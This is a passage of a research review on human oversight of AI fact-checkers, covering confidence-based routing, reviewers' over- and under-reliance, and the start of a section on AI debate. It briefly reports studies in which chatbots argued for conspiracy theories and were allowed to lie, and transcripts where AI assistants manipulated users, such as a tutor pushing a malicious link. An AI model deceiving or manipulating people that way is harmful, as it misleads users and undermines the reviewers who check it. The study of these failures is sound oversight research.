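Jain and colleagues ran their Google DeepMind checker 50 times on every sentence. The runs could differ in how they searched and how they read the results, and each ended with the verdict "accurate" or "inaccurate". A program discarded runs that broke certain rules, for example by quoting text missing from the search results, which left about 33 runs per sentence. The majority verdict became the checker's verdict, and the share of runs that agreed with it became the checker's confidence. If 20 of 33 runs approved the strawberry sentence and 13 rejected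 it, the checker would approve it with 61% confidence. Because there are only two verdicts, confidence can't fall below 50%.

The resulting confidence levels were fairly close to the checker's actual accuracy. But repeated runs reveal doubt only if they make different mistakes. If every run checks the comparison with blueberries and overlooks the raspberries, the checker approves the sentence with 100% confidence and no person sees it.

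The checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model. In the first wave of experiments, 475 online workers judged the 1,918 sentences without AI help, giving about 5.5 verdicts per sentence. The router kept the checker's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and used the workers' majority verdict on the other 280 sentences.

| Source of the verdicts | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences | Accuracy on the 280 low-confidence sentences |
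|---|---|---|
| Individual people | 75.1% | not reported |
| Majority of people | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| Checker | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| Router | 89.3% | 71.3% |

An appendix to the paper gives 84.7% instead of 80.6% for the majority on all sentences, but both figures are below the checker's.

Routing raised accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%, so about 30 more sentences received the right verdict. The router sent people 280 of 1,918 sentences, or 14.6%, and they were 10.8 percentage points more accurate than the checker on these, which accounts for the overall gain of 1.6 points. People in the first wave gave about 25 verdicts an hour, so judging the 280 sentences would take roughly 60 hours, or two hours for each additional right verdict. Having people judge every sentence would take almost seven times as long and be less accurate.

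Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold because it was among the best for these same sentences, so 89.3% is probably a little too high an estimate for new ones. But the gain doesn't depend on that exact threshold, since a range of thresholds below 74% also beat the checker alone.

### Choosing a threshold from an error limit

A developer can avoid this problem by setting the threshold on one set of labeled claims and applying it to others. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) start from the share of wrong verdicts a user will accept. For each possible threshold, they count how many verdicts the AI would give on the labeled examples and how many would be wrong, then calculate how high the true error rate could plausibly be given the sample size. For example, three wrong verdicts out of 100 are compatible with a true rate of up to about 7.6%, so a threshold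 with that result would fail a 5% limit. From the thresholds that pass, they pick the one that lets the AI judge the most answers. The calculation is strictly valid only for a threshold fixed in advance, and trying many thresholds weakens it, so they also offer a more cautious version.

In their system, an AI judge first checks an answer from memory. If it is too uncertain, it searches the web and tries again under a second uncertainty threshold. If it is still too uncertain, it leaves the answer for a person. The team tested four small judges on answers to four sets of factual questions, without the human step. The average share of wrong verdicts stayed within the set limit in every combination, but the AI judged few answers when the limit was strict. The table shows how many of Qwen3-8B's answers Qwen3-14B judged without a person. TriviaQA consists of trivia questions, and HotpotQA requires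 combining several facts.

| Limit on wrong verdicts | TriviaQA answers judged by the AI | HotpotQA answers judged by the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21% | 2% |
| 10% | 78% | 26% |
| 15% | 98% | 64% |
| 20% | 100% | 86% |

The limit covers only the AI's verdicts. With a 5% limit on HotpotQA, people would have to judge 98% of the answers, and their error rate could be far above 5%. In the first wave of the Google DeepMind experiments, people's majority verdicts were wrong on 29% of the sentences the router sent them. The limit also applies to wrong rejections and wrong acceptances combined, so it does not cap the share of false claims among those the AI accepts.

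The calculation also assumes that new claims resemble the labeled ones, but changes in search results seem to do little harm. When Badshah and colleagues repeated the searches for two of the question sets about three months later, many of the pages had changed, but the error rates stayed within the limits.

### What to show the reviewer

A router of this kind sends people the sentences that are hard for the checker. On the 280 sentences, the checker was less accurate than people, so it is not obvious that it can still help them. To test this, Jain and colleagues split a pool of online workers into ten groups. One group worked without AI, and each of the others saw different material from the checker. Six of these groups saw different combinations of the checker's reasoning (with the evidence behind it), its verdicts and its confidence. The other three saw, respectively, search results alone,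 search results with the quotes the checker had selected as evidence, and two full reports that argued for opposite verdicts.

Individual reviewers without help were right on 67.3% of the 280 sentences. Search results with selected quotes raised this to 73.3%, and none of the other eight forms of assistance produced a significant improvement. The table compares search results and quotes with a much fuller form of assistance, separating cases where the checker's own verdict was right from those where it was wrong.

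| What reviewers saw | Accuracy when the checker was right | Accuracy when the checker was wrong | Accuracy on all 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the checker | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The figure of 45% follows from the other two in its row. With reasoning and verdicts, reviewers gained a lot on the sentences that the checker had judged correctly, but they lost most of that gain on the others. The losses reflect *over-reliance*, which means following the AI when it is wrong and the reviewer would have done better alone. Adding the checker's confidence to the full report did not prevent over-reliance. Showing only the overall verdict and the confidence also did significant harm when the checker was wrong, but showing the overall verdict alone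 did not.

The quotes a checker selects can help a reviewer even when its verdict is wrong, because the checker may have misread them. For example, it might wrongly approve the strawberry sentence while quoting a passage that mentions raspberries have a similar vitamin C content. A reviewer who reads the passage without seeing the verdict has a fair chance of noticing this.

Neither search results alone nor the two opposing reports made a significant difference. Jain and colleagues suggest that reviewers may have ignored both. That seems less likely for the search results, since reviewers who saw only those spent more time per sentence than any other group.

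The evidence that selected quotes help reviewers is suggestive but not strong. The improvement had a *p*-value of 0.023, but the team compared nine forms of assistance with the same baseline. Even if none of them had any effect, there would be almost a one-in-five chance of at least one differing from the baseline by this much. In a separate experiment, reviewers could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their verdicts were right. In that experiment, reviewers who saw the quotes scored 72.4% and those without help scored 68.9%, a smaller difference that was not statistically significant. Reviewers offered the bonus still followed the AI's wrong verdicts.

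### How much of the gain came from practice

Majority verdicts need several reviewers per sentence, and the ten groups were too small for that. Jain and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with search results and selected quotes, and let people from the earlier experiments take part again. The 264 participants were individually right on 75.1% of the 280 sentences, and their majority was right on 84.5%. Using these majority verdicts in the router raised overall accuracy to 91.3%, a statistically significant improvement over the 89.3% achieved with the unassisted verdicts from the first wave.

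But the two sets of verdicts may differ in the workers' experience as well as the assistance. The unassisted verdicts came from the first experiment in the series, while many of the people who saw the quotes may have done the task before, which could have made them more accurate. In a third wave, workers from the same pool, who by then had more practice at checking facts, were individually right on 82.7% of all sentences without help, up from 75.1% in the first wave. Some of the improvement may be due to weaker workers dropping out.

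| Experiment | What reviewers saw | Individual accuracy on the 280 sentences | Overall accuracy with routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First wave | Nothing from the checker | not reported | 89.3% |
| Second wave | Nothing from the checker | 67.3% | not reported |
| Second wave | Search results and quotes | 73.3% | not reported |
| Follow-up open to earlier participants | Search results and quotes | 75.1% | 91.3% |
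| Third wave | Nothing from the checker | 74.1% | 90.3% |
| Third wave | Search results and quotes | not reported | 90.5% |
| Third wave | Full report with confidence | 70.0% | 88.9% |

Practiced people in the third wave, who had no help, were individually almost as accurate as the follow-up group that had the quotes. With routing, they reached 90.3%, halfway from 89.3% to 91.3%. This comparison could overstate how much practice contributed to the 91.3%, since the third wave had probably practiced more than the follow-up group. It could also understate it, because the third wave had only about 3.6 verdicts per sentence, and a majority of fewer people is usually less accurate.

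The number of reviewers can reverse the result of such a comparison. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), one set of factual questions at first had about seven unassisted verdicts per question but only about three assisted ones. The unassisted majority looked better because more people had voted, and the apparent effect of the assistance changed direction when the team removed the extra verdicts. Jain and colleagues limited the number of verdicts when comparing 89.3% with 91.3%, so group size does not explain that difference.

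The second wave gives the fairest estimate of the quotes' effect, because the groups with and without quotes worked at the same time. An improvement of 6 points on 14.6% of the sentences would raise overall accuracy by about 0.9 points. The quotes therefore probably account for about half of the 2-point difference for inexperienced reviewers, and practice for much of the rest. For practiced reviewers, the quotes added only 0.2 points, and their effect on the low-confidence sentences was not significant.

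Showing practiced reviewers the whole report, including the confidence level, lowered their individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. This was still well above the checker's 60.5%, so routing beat the checker alone even with this, the most harmful form of assistance. Varying the form of assistance according to the checker's confidence was no better than using one form throughout.

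### A smaller gain on a wider range of questions

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested routing on 1,886 questions from nine sources. These included factual questions, questions about long stories, graduate-level science, logic puzzles, and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be behaving suspiciously. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, answered each question 20 times. Three to five people from a group of 420 online workers, who were not experts in the subjects, also answered each question. The team left out one source because the AI was right on 98.3% of its questions. They used 40% of the remaining questions to set the thresholds and the other 952 to test the router.

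The AI was right on 68.9% of the test questions, and the majority answer among people was right on 49.9%. The best routing rules reached 69.3%, 0.4 points more than the AI alone.

| | People right | People wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 390 | 266 | 656 |
| AI wrong | 85 | 211 | 296 |
| Total | 475 | 477 | 952 |

People were right on 85 questions that the AI got wrong, or 8.9% of all questions, so perfect routing would have reached 77.8% accuracy. The actual router got only four more questions right than the AI alone. It sent nine of the 85 to people, but must also have replaced about five of the AI's right answers with wrong ones.

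The router missed most of the 85 because the AI was fairly confident about them. Xu and colleagues measured confidence by asking the AI how sure it was, then adjusted the figures to match its accuracy on the questions used to set thresholds. Average confidence was 81% on questions that both people and the AI answered correctly, 77% where only the AI was right, 65% where only people were right, and 52% where both were wrong. A low threshold therefore tends to pick out questions that people can't answer either. Both were wrong on 47% of the 122 test questions that the team selected for low confidence. Even the best threshold, chosen after seeing the test results, would have reached only 69.5%.

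On the transcripts, the AI was about as confident in its wrong verdicts as in its right ones, so its confidence did not help identify its errors. Yet transcript questions made up 28 of the 85 questions that only people got right. In one set of transcripts, people caught assistants that used social pressure, such as steering a conversation toward getting someone's email address, while the AI caught technical threats such as suspicious links.

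The study was too small to establish a gain of 0.4 points. Its *statistical power*, the chance of getting a significant result if the true gain is that size, was only 5.4%, barely more than the 5% expected if there were no gain. The team had planned for at least 1,500 questions, based on the effect that Jain and colleagues found, but tested the router on only 952. The result is therefore compatible with no gain or a gain of around 1 point.

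Experts might also have done much better on the hardest questions. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection of expert-level academic questions, people scored 12.5% and the AI 19.3%, so a router had few correct answers to choose from. Participants could also consult AI tools as long as they did not rely on them exclusively. If some used these tools, their mistakes may have resembled GPT-5-mini's, which would have reduced the number of questions that only people got right.

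### Two suggestions and divided questions

Xu and colleagues also tested two kinds of assistance on the low-confidence questions. In the first, people saw the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each, which might help them recognize when its first choice was wrong. Individual accuracy on the 122 test questions rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. People gained 17.4 points on questions the AI had answered correctly and 5.3 points, which was not significant, on those it had answered incorrectly. They had mostly become better at accepting correct answers that a router could have taken from the AI anyway, and overall accuracy with routing was again 69.3%.

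The second method, *subtask delegation*, divides the work within a single question. GPT-5-mini broke each question into about nine smaller ones, answered them and stated its confidence in each answer. People had to answer the ones where its confidence was below 80%, about a fifth of the total, and could comment on the others. GPT-5-mini then combined all the answers into one. For the strawberry sentence, GPT-5-mini might handle the comparison with blueberries itself, so that a person would only have to check the one with raspberries.

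The results varied widely by question type. The table shows the majority verdicts of people without help and the final answers from delegation.

| Type of question | Number of questions | People without help | Subtask delegation | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions requiring search | 20 | 45.0% | 55.0% | 30.0% |
| Long stories | 16 | 37.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 50.0% | 8.3% | 33.3% |
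| Suspicious behavior (three sources) | 17 | 52.9% | 0% | 82.4% |
| All low-confidence test questions | 122 | 35.2% | 29.5% | 37.7% |

The results on factual questions are the most encouraging for fact-checking. These questions often combine several facts that people can look up separately, and almost half of the smaller questions went to people. But the 10-point improvement on 20 questions is only two more right answers. On the long stories, almost none of the smaller questions went to people, so the gain probably came from the AI's own work.

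Delegation failed on the transcripts because GPT-5-mini broke the wrong question into parts. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link while talking about gardening. GPT-5-mini turned this into ten questions about weeds, plants and keeping cats away, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. On the science questions, it was sometimes highly confident about every step but still reached a wrong conclusion, so people weren't required to do anything.

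### Why the two studies differ

The 1.6-point gain in the Google DeepMind study and the 0.4-point gain in the study by Xu and colleagues are easier to compare if you look at how people and the AI did on the questions where the AI's confidence was low.

| | Jain and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI, all questions | 87.7% | 68.9% |
| Majority of people, all questions | 80.6% | 49.9% |
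| AI, low-confidence questions | 60.5% | 37.7% |
| Majority of people, low-confidence questions | 71.3% | 35.2% |
| Gain from routing | 1.6 points | 0.4 points |

On the low-confidence sentences in the Google DeepMind study, people were 10.8 points more accurate than the AI. In the other study, people were 2.5 points less accurate, so sending all 122 questions to them would have lowered overall accuracy slightly. The small gain came from more selective rules.

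The form of the questions is probably part of the reason. With two possible verdicts, a checker whose runs are almost evenly split is not much better than a coin toss, and a person who finds one good source can easily beat it. When a question has many possible answers, low confidence often means the question is hard, and a person who suspects the AI is wrong still has to find the right answer.

The gain from routing seems to have depended on subject matter too. On the factual questions that required search, the AI in the study by Xu and colleagues scored 86.7%, people scored 69.4%, and routing scored 88.3%. This gain of about 1.7 points is almost the same as in the Google DeepMind study. It amounts to three questions out of 180, so the close match could be a coincidence, but those are three of the four questions that the router gained in total. Routing may work better for facts that anyone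 can look up than for science problems or logic puzzles.

Two other differences between the studies explain less than they may seem to. Jain and colleagues measured confidence by agreement between runs. Xu and colleagues used the AI's own estimates, but they also tried agreement, and it was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Setting the threshold on separate questions was a stricter test, but it can't have made much difference, since even the best threshold chosen after seeing the results would have added only 0.6 points.

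### When people and AI are about equally accurate

If routing failed mainly because the AI was so far ahead of people, it should work better when the two are closer. Shi and colleagues tested this in 2026 with Sonnet and Gemini models on 3,957 items from eight datasets, which covered factual questions, reasoning, bias, and unsafe or deceptive behavior by AI. The majority vote of three people working without help was right on 62.5% of the items, and Sonnet was right on 65.3%. People were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the items, so perfect routing between them would have been right on 78.0%.

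The routers captured almost none of this. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and other settings, and for each they counted only the routing rule that did best on the test items. Even then, routing was on average 0.3 points less accurate than whichever was more accurate alone, people or AI. Routing improved accuracy in some combinations, but not consistently enough to show which rule a developer should choose in advance.

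Even when people and the AI are close in accuracy, the router needs a signal of which to trust on a given item. If you pick one of Sonnet's right answers and one of its wrong answers at random, the right one has the higher stated confidence 73% of the time, where chance would be 50%. For people, the figure is 64%, using the level of agreement among the three as the measure of confidence. Adjusting confidence levels to match average accuracy does not necessarily improve this signal. A model that states 70% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a router distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

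The content of a question might be a better guide to who should answer it, but rules based on content did not raise average accuracy when Shi and colleagues tested them. The rules came from patterns like those Xu and colleagues had noticed in factual questions. People tended to beat the AI when a single search was enough, as in finding the oldest film that Catherine Deneuve produced, while the AI did better on questions that link several facts. GPT-5.4-mini read each question and used the rules to decide whether a person or the AI should answer it. Accuracy averaged 1.1 points below that of the AI alone, which was not a significant difference. The rules raised accuracy on one dataset about lying but lowered it on a set of questions about different cultures, so patterns from one collection of questions may not hold for another.

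Shi and colleagues also tested giving people up to three suggested answers from Sonnet, and a version of subtask delegation that used Gemini. They showed the suggestions in random order and without confidence levels so that people would be less likely to pick the AI's top answer. Overall accuracy changed little, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with suggestions and 64.5% with delegation, but people corrected far fewer of the AI's errors. On items that Sonnet got wrong, people's majority answer was right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% with suggestions. On items that Gemini got wrong, it was right 36.2% of the time without help and 21.8% with delegation. Such assistance can therefore make people more accurate on average and still reduce the potential gain from routing.

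These comparisons are limited because the team recruited the groups in separate studies and could not show that it had assigned people to them at random. The assistants also could not search the web, while the comparison models could on the factual questions. This may be why suggestions lowered people's accuracy by 26.3 points on one set of factual questions, where looking up the answer would have worked better than choosing from a list an AI had written from memory.

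## Reviewers who defer to the AI

Showing people an AI's answers can raise their average accuracy and still make them worse at catching its mistakes than they would be alone. The opposite of this over-reliance is *under-reliance*, which means failing to follow the AI when it is right. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) defines over-reliance more broadly, as any acceptance of incorrect output. That definition includes cases where the AI did no harm, such as when a checker wrongly approves the strawberry sentence and the reviewer would have approved it anyway. To measure the harm, researchers have to test people with and without the AI, and score the claims it got right separately from those it got wrong.

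Deferring to an AI is often reasonable. A reviewer who knows no chemistry, but knows that a checker judges 75% of chemistry claims correctly, can be right just as often by always agreeing with it. Deference becomes a bias when the reviewer gives too little weight to evidence against the AI's answer. *Automation bias* is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to information that contradicts it. *Confirmation bias* is the broader tendency to favor information that fits what one already believes, wherever the belief came from.

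If a checker wrongly approves the strawberry sentence, a reviewer with automation bias may have the article on berries open and still skim past the raspberry figures, because they trust the checker's approval. A reviewer with confirmation bias may look for support, find the fourfold difference from blueberries and become more confident in the whole sentence. The two biases often occur together. A high rate of agreement with the AI doesn't by itself show that a reviewer has either bias, since a careful reviewer would also agree with an accurate checker most of the time.

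### An early success with an unreliable assistant

The 2022 trial by Bowman and colleagues gave reason to hope that people could get good answers from a model they could not trust. Participants chatted with a 52-billion-parameter Anthropic assistant. Some answered multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, many of which require specialist knowledge. Others answered questions from QuALITY about stories of around 5,000 words, with at most five minutes per question, too little time to read the story.

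| | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Assistant alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Assistant alone, best of 20 attempts at step-by-step reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Combined vote of four people with the assistant | 78.0% | 86.0% |

People using the assistant beat its best score by about 10 percentage points on both tasks, and beat their unaided scores by 18 and 28 points. On MMLU, participants learned to ask for individual facts before asking for an answer, and to restart the conversation to see whether the assistant would contradict itself. On the stories, they asked for quotations they could find in the text.

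However, the results for each task come from only four people. Bowman and colleagues excluded one participant per task who had done far better than the rest without help (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY), because sandwiching requires people who know less than the model. The assistant also made participants overconfident. When the four participants' combined confidence in an MMLU answer reached the maximum of 99%, the answer was right only 81% of the time.

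*Confirmation bias* reanalyzes the data behind the MMLU result and offers a less hopeful explanation. People may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the assistant's answer on the rest. Participants who got a question right had sent the assistant an average of 4.5 messages, and those who got it wrong had sent 5.6. In a repeat of the trial, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If people had succeeded mainly by cross-examining the assistant, one might expect those who got a question right to have sent more messages. The pattern does not prove the explanation, because hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more wrong answers.

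A rough calculation suggests that this strategy could account for the whole MMLU score. If people knew 43% of the answers and guessed among the four options on the rest, they would score 57% alone, as they did. If they kept the answers they knew and took the assistant's on the rest, they would score about 76%, almost exactly their actual score with its help. This assumes that people recognize what they know, and that the assistant is as accurate on the questions they can't answer as on the others. The same calculation for QuALITY gives 72%, well short of the actual 76.8%. That fits the new analysis, which found no link between conversation length and accuracy on QuALITY, where people could check the assistant against the story.

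The strategy stops working once the model knows everything its reviewers know, even if the model still makes many errors on questions beyond their knowledge.

### Questions that reviewers cannot answer themselves

*Confirmation bias* therefore used subjects that most people know little about: contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. In Study 1, 192 online workers each answered four questions with two possible answers. They first gave their own estimate and then chatted with GPT-3.5, which they knew was usually but not always right. When asked directly, the model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. Participants received tips based on the strategies that had seemed to work in 2022, but they could not look anything up.

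Participants' accuracy rose from about 55% before the conversation to 71% after it, significantly below the model's 75%. They would have done better by always accepting its original answer. They moved toward the model's answer less when it was wrong, so they were not deferring blindly. Of the 192 cases in which its original answer was wrong, they reached the right answer in 72. In 20 of those, the model had switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants drew out contradictions, pieced the answer together from the model's replies, or did both. Catching contradictions would work less well against a model that is wrong but consistent.

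Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the other half, but the difference was not statistically significant. The arguments helped on the questions the model had got wrong, although the team had not planned that comparison in advance. Participants who had not seen the arguments gave probabilities closer to the truth on average, partly because they trusted the model more and it was usually right.

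Participants in Study 1 had a median of seven minutes per question and no outside sources, so they may not have had a fair chance to catch the model's errors. Study 2 gave participants more time and web access. The team paid 106 freelancers to research 48 questions each, for about 20 minutes per question. For each question, the freelancers gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer, gave a second estimate, did their research, and gave a final estimate. GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a list of points to look up, written by GPT-4 to help them check its answer.

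The research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the false ones. Confidence in false answers also rose among freelancers working under revised terms that paid $15 for each right answer. The team attributes this to confirmation bias, since people may have grown surer of an answer whenever they found support for any part of it. The lists did not help, as freelancers who received them were right on 73% of the questions and those who did not were right on 74%. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

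Confirmation bias is a plausible explanation for the rising confidence, but the experiment does not rule out another. A quick search may also point to the wrong answer on the questions GPT-4 got wrong. To separate the two explanations, the team would have needed to compare how confident the freelancers were on those questions with how confident people were after doing the same research without seeing GPT-4's answer.

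Ten people researched the questions without any AI and averaged 73%, about the same as those who saw GPT-4's answers. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Because the group was so small and wasn't part of the random assignment, these results can't show that the AI held good researchers back. But they raise the possibility that the AI helps some people and harms others, which an average would hide.

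### Convincing explanations of wrong verdicts

In an earlier experiment, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) directly measured how much harm a wrong explanation does. They asked 80 online workers to judge claims about facts in Wikipedia that other people had written to be deceptive. Half of the claims were false. The workers saw each claim either alone or with one of four aids: ten Wikipedia passages, an explanation by the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT that included its verdict, both the passages and the explanation, or two explanations that argued for opposite verdicts.

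| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both verdicts | 73% | 56% |

When ChatGPT was wrong about a claim, people who read its explanation agreed with it 65% of the time. But people who saw only the claim were wrong on 51% of the same claims, so the explanation lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points. On the claims that ChatGPT got right, its explanation raised accuracy by 26 points.

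Over all claims, people were right 74% of the time with the explanation and 73% with the passages, compared with 59% for the claim alone. The explanation took them one minute per claim and the passages two and a half. This near tie depends on how often the AI is right. If *a* is the AI's accuracy, *G* the gain from the explanation when the AI is right and *L* the loss when it is wrong, the overall change in people's accuracy is

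*a* × *G* − (1 − *a*) × *L*.

Reviewers who saw the AI's explanation were 8 points more accurate than those who saw passages when the AI was right, and 19 points less accurate when it was wrong. The explanation therefore improves overall accuracy only if the AI is right on more than about 70% of claims. ChatGPT was right on 78%. If an AI were right on 95%, the same effects would put the explanation almost 7 points ahead.

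The rates would probably not stay the same with a stronger model. In about 41% of the cases where people resisted ChatGPT's wrong explanations, they noticed that the explanation contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT rejected a claim about the burial of the American judge Charles Evans Hughes and then gave details that supported it. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes of this kind, so its remaining errors are probably harder to spot.

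Newer research suggests that models' errors have not become easier to spot. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked an AI's answers about documents. Those who also read an AI explanation relied on the answers more than those who had only the document, and they missed errors. Those who saw retrieved passages relied on the answers less. People did not say that they trusted the explanation more than the other materials, but they did put more trust in the AI that had produced the answers. Asking reviewers whether they trust an explanation may therefore not reveal how much it influences them.

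Models can also be persuasive when they deliberately argue for falsehoods. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with a chatbot that argued either for or against it. With several leading models, arguing against the theory did not consistently change average belief more than arguing for it, although it more often produced large changes. The researchers told the models which side to argue and allowed them to lie, so the experiment is a better guide to a deliberately misleading checker than to an honest one that makes mistakes.

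### Reviewers who trust themselves too much

People can also rely too little on an AI. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found this in a fact-checking experiment with about 3,500 online workers. The participants judged statements based on Wikipedia, 65% of which were true. They could search the web, earned a bonus for accuracy and saw the right answer after each statement. The AI was GPT-4o without web access. It gave only the probability that a statement was true, without reasons. The researchers had adjusted these probabilities to match how often such statements were true.

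Agarwal and colleagues summarize people's behavior with a function *V*(*x*), the chance that a person judges a statement correctly after seeing that the AI gives it a probability *x* of being true. Anyone who always follows the AI is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. In the first round of the experiment, *V*(*x*) was below this level whenever the AI's probability was under 33% or over 69%, so people would have done better on those statements by following the AI. But when the AI's probability was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so their own judgment helped where the AI's answer was no better than a coin flip.

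In the second round, the team compared five ways of dividing the work.

| Who judged the statements | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without seeing the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People, with one of three probabilities (low, medium or high) | 72.5% |
| AI if confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% |
| AI if confident, otherwise people with its probability | 74.9% |

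GPT-4o alone would have scored 73.3%. People were more accurate when they saw its probability, but still less accurate than the AI alone. The best results came from letting the AI judge the statements it was confident about and leaving the rest to people. This beat the AI alone by 1.6 points, the same gain Jain and colleagues found with their router. Showing people the AI's probability on the statements left to them made almost no difference.

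People also put in less effort when they could see the AI's probability. They reported using outside sources on 63% of statements instead of 69%, and spent 45 seconds on each instead of 48. They reacted more strongly to confident ratings. In the first round, they spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when it rated it as equally likely to be true or false. The effect on the quality of people's own information was small overall, and clearest on statements that the AI rated as probably false, where their own information pointed to the right answer 2.7 percentage points less often.

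Most of the under-reliance came from overconfidence. Of the statements that people called definitely false in the first round, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that people gave the AI's probability roughly the right weight but gave their own findings far too much. Correcting the overconfidence would have made people 1.7 points more accurate, while correcting their slight neglect of the AI would have added only 0.1. These estimates assume that everyone combines the two kinds of information in the same way. They also may not apply to experts, since an earlier study by some of the same researchers found that radiologists gave the AI too little weight and were not overconfident.

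This result does not contradict the experiments that found over-reliance. An explanation can mislead people about a claim they would otherwise have judged correctly, but a percentage alone contains no argument to persuade them. The participants also had web access and constant feedback, which may have encouraged them to rely on their own research. And reviewers can make both mistakes, overruling the AI on some claims when it is right and deferring to it on others when it is wrong. Agarwal and colleagues measured people's accuracy at each level of AI confidence, which shows that they lost accuracy overall but can't show how often the AI led them to abandon a correct verdict.

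Under-reliance does more harm as the AI improves. The team estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, assuming that people respond to a given probability as they did in 2024. With web access, Sol alone was right on 86.4% of a sample of 5,000 statements. If people saw its probabilities and made every decision, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. The best division of work would have people decide 13.9% of the statements and would reach 86.7%, barely better than Sol alone.

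### What might help

Showing reviewers arguments for both verdicts reduces over-reliance, but it can lose as many correct judgments as it gains. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, it raised participants' accuracy from 35% to 56% when ChatGPT's verdict was wrong and lowered it from 87% to 73% when the verdict was right. The model could argue well for either side. For the false claim that Joe Torre ranked third in career wins among baseball managers, one explanation confirmed the invented ranking and the other correctly put Torre fifth. Study 1 of *Confirmation bias* found no such drop in accuracy, perhaps because participants could still ask the model which answer it preferred. Formal debate between AIs builds on the same idea.

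Another common proposal is to have reviewers commit to a judgment before they see the AI's. Participants in both studies of *Confirmation bias* did this, and they still became more confident in wrong answers. Neither study had a comparison group that skipped the first estimate, so we can't tell whether making one reduced the problem. Committing first may also help little when reviewers know nothing about the subject, because a first guess of 50% gives them no reason to resist the AI's judgment.

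Access to evidence looks more promising, provided that people read it. Warren and colleagues mention earlier research in which people opened the links in an AI's answer only 22 to 28% of the time. In their own experiment, 208 online workers saw an AI fact-checker's verdict and could click to open two pieces of evidence without leaving the page. The workers called the evidence the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong, but used it less when they also had a written explanation. Those who trusted the AI more tended to use the explanations, while those who trusted it less tended to use the evidence. The people most likely to over-rely on the AI may therefore be the least likely to look at evidence that could correct them. Jain and colleagues avoided this problem when they showed reviewers only search results and selected quotes.

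The order of the AI's suggestions also matters. Xu and colleagues noticed that people who saw the AI's two most likely answers tended to focus on the first and discount the second, even when the second was right. Shuffling the suggestions may not be enough to prevent this, since Shi and colleagues found that shuffled suggestions still led people to correct fewer of the AI's errors.

Financial incentives have had little effect so far. In Study 1, some participants knew they could earn a £6 bonus if their way of questioning the model improved another AI's accuracy, and they did no better than the rest. That bonus was a weak incentive to get each answer right, but Study 2 offered a strong one of $15 per right answer.

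Training might address overconfidence more directly. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Alex Moehring suggests teaching people to reason better about probabilities and to combine several pieces of information. Moehring also proposes training AI tools to focus on information the person is not already looking at. For the strawberry sentence, such a tool would skip the blueberries, which any reviewer will check, and point to the raspberries. The fact-checking experiment did not test either idea.

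A reviewer who never sees a checker's verdict may still defer to the chatbot that made the claim. According to *Confirmation bias*, people who believe a model is highly capable may lean toward its answer before any oversight begins. Hiding the checker's verdict doesn't help with this, because reviewers have to see the chatbot's answer to review it.

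## Debate between AI models before a judge

In a *debate*, two AI models argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge decides which answer is right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a way to train models on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Both models state an answer and then take turns making short statements. The judge picks the model that gave the most true and useful information, and the other model loses. In this original version, the models choose their own answers and may agree. Most experiments instead assign the right answer to one model and a wrong answer to the other.

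Suppose one model defends the strawberry sentence, and its opponent objects that the comparison with raspberries is false. The first model replies that the article gives no vitamin C figure for raspberries, and the opponent answers that the article lists it as ascorbate. The judge now needs to check only one line of the article, and can ignore the blueberries and what counts as a "good source".

### Why debate might favor the truth

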